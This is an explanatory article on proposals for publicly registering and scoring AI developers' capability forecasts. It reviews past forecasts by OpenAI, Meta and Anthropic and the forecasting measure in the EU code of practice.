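# Public registration and scoring of AI developers' capability forecasts

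## What the proposal is and where it comes from

Public registration of capability forecasts is an AI governance proposal under which developers would publish forecasts of their large AI models before training them. Each forecast would be dated and checkable, and would state what the model will score on named tests or be able to do. After training, someone would compare the forecast with the results and publish a score for its accuracy. A developer that did this for several models would build up a track record. No company or government runs the full scheme, but parts of it exist. The best-known early attempt is OpenAI's predictions about its model GPT-4.

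Many of the precautions that AI companies promise depend on what a model can do, and the proposal responds to the difficulty of preparing them in time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter control over release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, calls such promises "if-then commitments". Nobody can test whether a model has reached a threshold until the model exists, and some of the precautions have to be in place by then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) why tests just before release come too late. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it inside the company, and it may pursue unintended goals while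 still in training. METR therefore urged developers to forecast the capabilities of future models and to avoid building any that their safeguards could not handle.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the timing problem by basing their rules on training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it reviewed uses training compute in this way. A developer can estimate compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. But the same paper calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and none of the three correlations is perfect. A capability forecast would be available just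 as early and would directly address capability, which the safety frameworks focus on, but it might be wrong.

### How developers make a model, and what they can predict about it

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of text and at each point predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one. The training procedure keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the predictions improve. Developers track progress with the loss:

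L = −(1/N) × the sum, over N tokens, of log p(token, given the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^L, which expresses the loss in a form that is easier to picture. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a sample of OpenAI's own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

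Loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers add computing power, data or model size. A scaling law is a curve fitted to that relationship. By training small models and extending the curve, a developer can estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

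After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever earned a high score. This stage teaches the model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant, and its results can't be predicted from the pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released loss figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, calculates that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a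 year and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. An outsider extending the old trend would have missed this acceleration. OpenAI might not have, because it knew what it was about to train, and this is a good part of the case for asking developers rather than outsiders for forecasts.

Once a model exists, its developer scores it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. The score depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A forecast of a score is therefore much less informative if it omits the test conditions. Developers also test for dangerous-capability levels, which are defined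 degrees of ability that call for stronger safeguards, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic calls these AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels, and the EU's code of practice uses the term systemic risk tiers.

Predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss is harder than predicting the loss itself. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he adds that he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His claim is difficult to check because developers have left little public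 record of what they expected, and a registry would provide that record.

### What registration adds

The scheme borrows from medicine. Before enrolling patients, the investigators of a clinical trial file a dated entry in a public database, stating which treatment they will test, on whom, and which outcome will decide whether it worked. Registration targets two abuses. The first is hiding results. A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the favourable ones, and doctors would never learn of the others. With registration, there is a public record of each trial even if its results never appear. The second is outcome switching. Investigators can measure a dozen things and, when the data are in, present whichever looks best as the outcome the trial was designed to test. Readers can detect this by looking up the registered outcome. Compliance has been uneven, but the design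 is simple and other fields have copied it.

Both abuses have counterparts in AI. A developer could make ten predictions internally and mention only the two that came true. It could forecast a score on one benchmark and report its score on another, or report a score on the same benchmark with more attempts allowed per question. Comparisons can also go wrong without bad faith. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence after its author found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and that testing protocols changed.

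Machine-learning researchers have already tried pre-registration, which means placing a prediction or study plan on a public, timestamped record before the result is known. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes an exercise in which practising researchers used a registration template. Without it, several of them might have produced biased estimates of how well their models would do on new data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI tests, includes a question on whether the testers publicly registered their design before they built the test. Both concern methods, as do clinical trial registries, which don't require investigators to state the result they expect. A forecast registry would require the expected result so that it could be scored.

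A registry entry would hold one forecast with its target, test conditions, probabilities and scoring date. For example, a developer might give a 70% chance that its next model will score between 60% and 70% on a named benchmark, with web search and one attempt per question, and a 10% chance that the model will reach the company's own danger level for cyberattacks. The results would be due sixty days after training ends.

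In the version of the scheme discussed here, the only sanction is damage to a developer's reputation. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national databases with legal force. Developers would have to register their models before public release or be fined a percentage of annual turnover, and third parties could use only registered models. The databases would hold facts about finished models, such as size, training compute and test results. A legislature could impose a similar fine on developers that failed to file a forecast. But fining developers for forecasts that turned out wrong would give them a reason to register only what they were already sure of.

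### The closest written proposals

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", as appropriate, and to be publicly transparent about how they did so, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what these two promises could mean together. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, listed eight things that a company could share before a large training run, either with the public or with trusted bodies such as its home government:

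- when training should begin and end;
- how much compute it will use;
- what the pretraining data contain, for instance whether they include biological sequences;
- the expected capability level, with an assessment of risks and of whether the model will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training;
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, what powers it and how large it is;
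- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures in place;
- which internal and external teams will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

The expected capability level is the capability forecast, and several of the other items can be used to check it. Scaling laws imply rough proportions between compute, data, training time and capability, so people would have reason to question a company that announced a huge training run but only a modest model.

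Belfield expects three kinds of benefit. Governments, testers and public services would have time to prepare for a new model. Risk assessment would improve, because whether a model will cross a threshold is a central part of that assessment, and security agencies could help protect the data and the cluster. The third benefit, accountability, matters most for a registry. Outsiders could return to a company's statements after training, and again at release, to check whether it had done what it said. They could also compare companies that shared accurate and precise information with those that were vague. Belfield thinks the paperwork would take little extra work, since companies that keep their Seoul promises must already hold these predictions, though he concedes that some items are commercially sensitive. He does not propose a rule for scoring the accuracy of forecasts or name anyone to score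 them.

Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written at the research institute GovAI, supplies a judge. Alan Chan's starting point is that a test shows how a model behaves in the test, while users will put it in situations that no tester tried. One way to find out whether a developer understands its model well enough to bridge that gap is to make the developer predict the results of tests it has not yet run. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation. In his main example, a regulator runs one on a developer that wants permission to release a model:

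1. The regulator takes the developer's own test results and builds a new set of tests, in the same category of task but with more varied inputs.
2. It places the developer in a monitored setting where nobody can run the new tests on the model.
3. It describes the new tests in detail.
4. It asks, for each one, whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer answers.
6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model does.

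A developer that gets about half the answers right is doing no better than chance, and the regulator might then demand more tests, impose closer monitoring or block release. But raw accuracy can mislead. If the model fails 90 of 100 tests, someone who answers "no" every time scores 90% without showing any understanding of the model. Chan's suggested standard avoids this problem by requiring the developer to beat a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. He also notes that underestimating a dangerous ability does more harm than overestimating it, but that a regulator that punished underestimates more heavily would teach developers to exaggerate. He suggests that the judge could also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, or look for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

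Chan doubts whether the exercise is worth the effort. A developer unsure of its tests could run more of them instead of predicting results. Prediction accuracy might also vary too little between developers or models to be informative. Perhaps all developers predict poorly, which would be useful to learn but would not need repeated measurement. He leaves open who should run the evaluations and how much the developer should know beforehand.

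Forecasting is also harder under a pre-training registry than in Chan's setting, where the developer can reason from a finished model and a first batch of results. A developer registering a forecast before training has only smaller models, a plan and a scaling law. It doesn't need a monitored room, though, because there are no results yet for it to see.

### What the scheme needs in order to work

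Registration can change how developers behave only if four things happen in sequence. Developers must make forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, then publish the results, including the embarrassing ones. Someone must then score the forecasts, and someone who matters to the firm must care about the score.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra is writing about safety claims in general, but a forecast that a model will be "significantly more capable" has the same problem.

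As long as the developer runs the tests, it also decides whether to publish the results. Chan warns in a footnote that such a developer might adjust the results to fit its predictions. Registration lets others see when a result is missing, but it doesn't stop the developer from adjusting the results it reports.

Scoring a forecast takes more than checking how close it came to the result. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) lists what earlier work on sudden new abilities had lacked: a prediction made in advance, uncertainty ranges that contain the outcome as often as they should, a count of false alarms, and a blind trial of the finished method. In a test that met this standard, the researchers fixed their forecasting rule and applied it once to ten new training runs. All ten outcomes fell inside the predicted ranges, and there were no false alarms in eighteen runs where the researchers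 had deliberately blocked the ability from appearing. But these were small models, which a laboratory can train by the dozen. A leading company trains few large models, so its track record would grow slowly.

The least certain part of the proposal is whether customers, investors, insurers, employees or regulators would care how well a developer predicts. Belfield and Chan both argue that good predictions would earn trust, but neither shows that they do. One episode suggests that disclosure by one company, with some public pressure, can draw disclosure from another. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on November 22, 2026, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to follow, and on December 4 Kaplan released Anthropic's own curve, describing it as a response in kind. However, both companies disclosed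 measurements of models they had already trained, so neither risked being proved wrong.

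## Forecasts that AI developers have published, and how they turned out

OpenAI and Meta have published forecasts of how particular models would score, and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly predicted what AI would be able to do by a given date. The score forecasts were accurate as far as anyone can check, but both companies published them only after they knew the results. The executives made their predictions in advance, but worded them loosely enough that people still disagree about whether one came true. OpenAI itself judged whether another had come true.

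### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A model of that size costs too much to train by trial and error, so its engineers looked for training methods whose results on small models would carry over to large ones. They tested these methods by making two predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI published in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

One of OpenAI's forecasts was of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own source code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after the training run began, the engineers fitted a scaling law to models trained with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less, and extended the curve. They used no partial results from the run. On the published chart, GPT-4's final loss falls on the curve or very near it.

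OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed, on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI charts the result for only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except mainly for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

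OpenAI writes that it "registered" the HumanEval predictions, a word that suggests stricter timing than it describes. Its engineers recorded them at some point before training ended, using only information from before it began, and OpenAI does not say where. They made the loss prediction after the run had started. OpenAI published both in March 2023, about seven months after GPT-4 finished training.

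Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the exercise. OpenAI measured the loss on private source code. HumanEval is public, but OpenAI sorted the problems using its own smaller models, and it did not report a prediction of the ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67% for GPT-4. Both charts show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI withheld the total. It also withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. It gave no probabilities with its predictions, so a reader who trusts the charts can see that the predictions were close but can't tell how confident OpenAI was in them.

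OpenAI did not report predicting GPT-4's most widely noticed results, such as its score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. It acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a gamble was a sensible decision regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

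OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It does not appear to have done so publicly for any later model. Its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, give test results for models that already exist. Pachocki's loss figures of November 2026 also described finished models, and the further capabilities he expected at lower loss were too vague to test. OpenAI may well have kept making predictions internally, since it has to plan its training runs, and its 2023 plan did not say that the register would be public.

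### Llama 3

Meta made a similar forecast for the largest version of Llama 3, released in July 2024. It predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Meta's researchers first used small models to estimate how much probability the large one would give to the correct answers. They then converted that estimate into a share of questions answered correctly, using a second curve fitted partly to the older Llama 2 models. The small models had used up to 10^22 operations in training, and the large one used 3.8 × 10^25, several thousand times as many. Meta reported that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

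Outsiders can check more of Meta's forecast than of OpenAI's predictions. Meta published the model's size, training compute and weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the questions and confirm the score. They can't confirm when Meta made the forecast, because Meta published it together with the result. The forecast was also less impressive than the gap in compute might suggest, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge. Anyone could have guessed without a scaling law that Meta's new flagship would score above 90%.

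### Scoring a forecast when the developer withholds results

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, an independent blogger posted predictions about it based on published scaling laws and data from older models. After the release, the blogger could not grade all of the predictions because OpenAI had released too little information.

The clearest result was on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The blogger had predicted 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecast was too low by about 8% of the actual score, which the blogger considered fairly accurate. A reader objected that the blogger had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it actually got wrong. Both calculations are correct, but the blogger and the reader reached opposite verdicts because nobody had chosen a measure of error beforehand.

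The blogger also forecast that training would take about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI never published the true figure, so the blogger used an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, which was about four times as high. The predicted loss was even harder to grade, because OpenAI had measured loss on its private source code and the blogger had predicted it for ordinary text. The blogger therefore estimated the loss from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same kind of fitted relationship that had produced the forecast. The result was 1.85, against a prediction of 1.87. This close match is a weak test of the forecast, because any flaw in the relationship between loss and MMLU scores would have affected both numbers.

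A developer grading its own forecasts would not have these problems, because it has all the figures. Outsiders could grade the forecasts only if a registry required developers to report each result on the same test and in the same units as the prediction.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of this kind in March 2025, in a public interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months, around March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The second forecast is weaker, because by saying "may" he committed himself to very little.

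Amodei did not say whether he meant all the code in the world, the code at leading technology companies or the code at Anthropic. He also didn't define "writing" code. AI systems produce many short scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Including them makes the AI share considerably higher than counting only merged code, which programmers have added to a shared codebase.

The verdicts varied accordingly. Just over six months after the interview, reporters at The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's model Claude to grade the forecast. Claude interpreted it as covering all code and gave it an F. But that autumn Amodei told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many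 teams, but not uniformly.

The most careful grading is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood read Amodei's forecast generously, as applying to Anthropic alone. From his public remarks and from private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If throwaway scripts were included, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood concluded that the forecast had failed in a straightforward sense and that Amodei should have admitted it.

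Redwood Research also estimated the size of the error. It took "three to six months" to mean roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and it expected the 90% mark to take nine to fifteen months. It guessed that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. But Redwood had not published a forecast with probabilities in March 2025, so it was comparing Amodei's public statement with a forecast it believed it would have made. A registry would rule out such claims.

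In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had put the share of AI-generated code across the company at "pretty much 100%". In March, a year after the interview, the technology blog Daring Fireball revisited Amodei's forecast, which it had expected to find laughable. It concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that his remarks had been wrong mainly in being too facile.

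Anthropic later published a measured figure in *When AI builds itself*, reporting that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. A footnote explains that Anthropic leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line's origin and some of the remaining lines are machine-generated too.

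Amodei's forecast missed its deadline for merged code even at Anthropic, the company best placed to fulfil it. Fourteen months after the interview, Anthropic still reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code, not more than 90%, though gaps in its tracing may account for the difference. The forecast was less accurate for professional programming as a whole. Yet Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about the pace. Anthropic says Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of slow change would have been much further off.

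The forecast may not have been about anything important. Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A developer could therefore register a forecast about lines of code and get it right without the public learning much about what its models can do.

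In the same interview, Amodei made another forecast that attracted far less attention but is closer to what a registry would hold. He said that Anthropic's models were approaching AI Safety Level 3, the company's threshold for models that could give an unskilled person serious help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. "We may actually hit that this year", he added. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the Level 3 safeguards switched on. The company said it had not established that the model had reached the threshold but could no longer rule it out. The forecast gave a useful warning two months before the release, but whether it came true depends on whether applying the safeguards as a precaution counts as reaching the threshold.

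### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Also in March 2025, Anthropic responded to a White House request for advice on a national plan for AI. In its formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission with the words "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

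These are different forecasts. The submission gives an earliest plausible date, which Anthropic could defend even if powerful AI came in 2035. The website gives an expected date and narrows the period to early 2027. It also credits the claim to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, where he wrote more cautiously that such systems could arrive as early as 2026 or could take much longer. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years, and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. Of the four forecasts, only this one includes a probability, and its period runs to early 2029.

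The submission defines powerful AI by four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- the ability to use every interface available to a person doing digital work;
- the ability to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks;
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

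A system could have some of these properties and not others, and Anthropic's submission does not name a test for matching a Nobel laureate. The same document makes a more precise projection about power, that by 2027 training a single leading model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts.

In November 2025 Redwood Research tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable. It reasoned that systems of the kind Anthropic described should be able, with little or no human help, to do AI research, most remote scientific research within a given company, and the great majority of remote office jobs. The forecast would fail if AI systems obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, because some of Anthropic's statements suggested a higher probability and others a lower one. Redwood's own estimate was 6%.

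Because July 2027 was far off, Redwood Research also worked out the milestones that should come before it if Anthropic was right. AI should be making research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September, and it should have taken over research engineering almost entirely by December. Redwood itself expected much slower progress, with a speed-up of perhaps 2 times by early 2027. Its main evidence was METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. Redwood extended that trend to 16 hours at the end of 2026.

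Models reached that level early. According to Anthropic, METR had found by mid-2026 that a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with that model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Both figures still suggest that progress in 2026 was faster than Redwood had expected, though they don't settle whether Anthropic's forecast will come true. Intermediate forecasts like Redwood's are useful because they let people with opposing views compare their expectations with events more than a year before the main question falls due. Redwood had to invent these milestones on Anthropic's behalf because the only earlier Anthropic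 forecast it could find was Amodei's remark about code.

The period that Anthropic named has now begun. The dispute over code suggests that people will disagree about whether this forecast came true, because Anthropic named no judge and its two documents give different expiry dates.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might miss these goals, but he thought the public should know about them.

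About six months before the first deadline, Pachocki explained in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* what OpenAI meant by an intern. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he described a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It now defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

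The two definitions are close, and OpenAI may always have had the same system in mind, but the difference affects how to read the evidence it published alongside its announcement. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Someone who delegates a task usually hopes not to have to intervene, but the September definition allowed it, since the system only has to work under human direction. OpenAI also didn't say how often a system had to succeed to qualify as an intern.

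According to the announcement, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments, while people decided what needed doing.

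OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", and Fortune (2026) reported this, noting that the metrics were the company's own. OpenAI also chose the definition, and no outsider had the data to assess the claim independently. The claim may well be true, since the published figures show heavy daily use and OpenAI volunteered the fact about interventions.

The intern was also a goal rather than a forecast. A company can add staff and computing power to meet a goal, or settle for the easiest version of it as the date approaches, so meeting it shows effort as much as foresight. OpenAI gave no probability either, so nobody can tell whether its staff thought the intern nearly certain or very unlikely.

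The 2028 goal has the same weaknesses. Hvylya reported that OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated system of many agents that could tackle problems too large or complex for people. In September OpenAI described an automated researcher that would help advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. A system could meet the September description while falling well short of the one Hvylya reported. The goal would be much closer to a registry entry if OpenAI now published a test, a required success rate and the name of an outside judge.

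### Why these cases give no rate of accuracy

Developers can forecast some scores from much smaller models, so it would be feasible to require such forecasts in a registry. But the published outcomes don't give a reliable success rate, because developers waited until they had the results to choose which technical forecasts to make public. OpenAI charted one of six groups of HumanEval problems, and Meta described a forecast for one benchmark. Either company may have made other predictions that failed and were never disclosed.

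Executives' statements are selected differently, because reporters and critics remember the bold ones. Amodei's claim about code has been publicly graded at least four times, while his remark about AI Safety Level 3 drew almost no comment, although it mattered more for safety. Counting executives' well-known statements would therefore probably make them look worse at forecasting than they are, and counting published technical forecasts would make developers look better.

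Public grading can also affect how many forecasts developers publish. Redwood Research worried that its criticism of Amodei would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promised to go out of its way to praise those who made meaningful ones. Anthropic was open to this criticism because it had given an official date for AI of this kind. As far as Redwood Research knew in November 2025, no other AI company had done so.

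## What current rules and company frameworks require developers to forecast

Under a European Union code of practice, AI developers estimate when their models will reach the next dangerous-capability level. The code appears to be the only current set of rules that includes capability forecasts. Developers send the estimates to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, and don't have to publish them. In their published safety frameworks, OpenAI, xAI and Google appear to give no dates for reaching any level. Anthropic gives one date, without a probability.

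### The EU code's forecasting measure

Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can comply with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. The Act is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

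The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires forecasts in Measure 1.1(2)(c). Each company that signs must write a safety framework. In it, the company must estimate, for every risk with defined tiers, when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its current models have reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts produced jointly with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

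Companies define the tiers themselves, but each tier must describe model capabilities and be measurable. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Each risk must always have at least one tier that the model has not reached, so each signatory must give the AI Office at least four estimates. When a model passes the highest tier for one of these risks, the company must define a new tier and estimate when its models will reach it.

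These estimates, unlike registry entries, are not tied to a particular model. A company estimates when one of its models will pass a tier, but doesn't have to say whether the next one will. It must approve its framework at least two weeks before putting a covered model on the market, and then reassess it at least once a year. Between reassessments, it could start and finish several training runs.

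The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it. Companies publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and the code does not require them to include the timeline estimates.

Signatories also give the AI Office a vaguer kind of forecast in a report on each model, which they submit by the time they release the model. They describe in general terms how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of more advanced models may differ. They also report developments that could change the risks, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities. A company normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

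The AI Office could use these documents to score the timeline estimates, since it has dated versions of each framework and model reports that contain the test results and describe how testers drew out the model's abilities. But the code does not assign anyone to do this, and its preamble allows companies to treat what they tell the AI Office about future developments as "subject to change". The code comes closest to scoring in its rule on safety margins, which requires companies to leave room for error when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. One suggested factor in setting the margin is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that kept reaching tiers earlier than it expected ought to leave more room, but the company itself would assess its record.

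Companies also have a reason to estimate late dates. If a company can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before going ahead, such as by restricting the model's release. Predicting an early crossing may therefore bring extra obligations, while the code sets no specific penalty for an estimate that turns out to be too late. Public scores would put some pressure on companies to estimate earlier dates.

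The AI Office may lack the staff for this work. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. The Commission would not need a new law to introduce scoring, because the AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and can issue guidance in between, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed guide to another part of the code with a checklist for companies. In a similar guide to the forecasting measure, the Commission could ask for probabilities and explain how the AI Office would check them.

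### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a more demanding estimate could look like. METR wrote it as the framework of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the EU code, while warning that it might not fully comply. For each risk, the developer fills in:

- the probability that it will develop a model beyond its current highest tier within a stated number of months;
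- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its estimate;
- a justification;
- the underlying assumptions;
- the factors that make the estimate uncertain.

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer forecasts a 10% chance of passing the tier by April 2027, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of December 2028. These dates are its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If it passes the tier in February 2027, it had given that outcome less than a 10% chance. A good forecaster will see a result before its 10th percentile date in only about one in ten forecasts.

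The EU code would also accept a forecast of "six to eighteen months" with no probability attached. If a model crossed the threshold after four months, nobody could tell whether the developer had been badly wrong or had only meant to give a rough range. Stated assumptions would also help explain a miss. A developer that had assumed a certain amount of computing power and then bought twice as much could show that its plans had changed, not that it had misunderstood its models.

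METR's example tiers are specific enough to test. In its tier for cyberattacks, a model can solve, half the time, offensive hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. One of its criteria for AI research is similar but uses machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. If a company had adopted the research tier in August 2025, when METR last updated the draft, its models might well have passed it within a year, judging by the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. Estimates about tiers can therefore be checked quickly, and a company that made them for several risks would build a track record faster than its small number of large training runs might suggest.

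### What companies publish

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company may have given the AI Office estimates that it left out of its public documents, so a company without a public forecast hasn't necessarily broken the code. But outsiders can't build a track record for it.

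OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both its public summary under the EU code and its framework under California law. OpenAI describes three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model in the top cyber tier could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI doesn't say which tiers its current models have reached or when it expects to reach the next ones. It lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory, so a forecast about that risk would have no tier to refer to.

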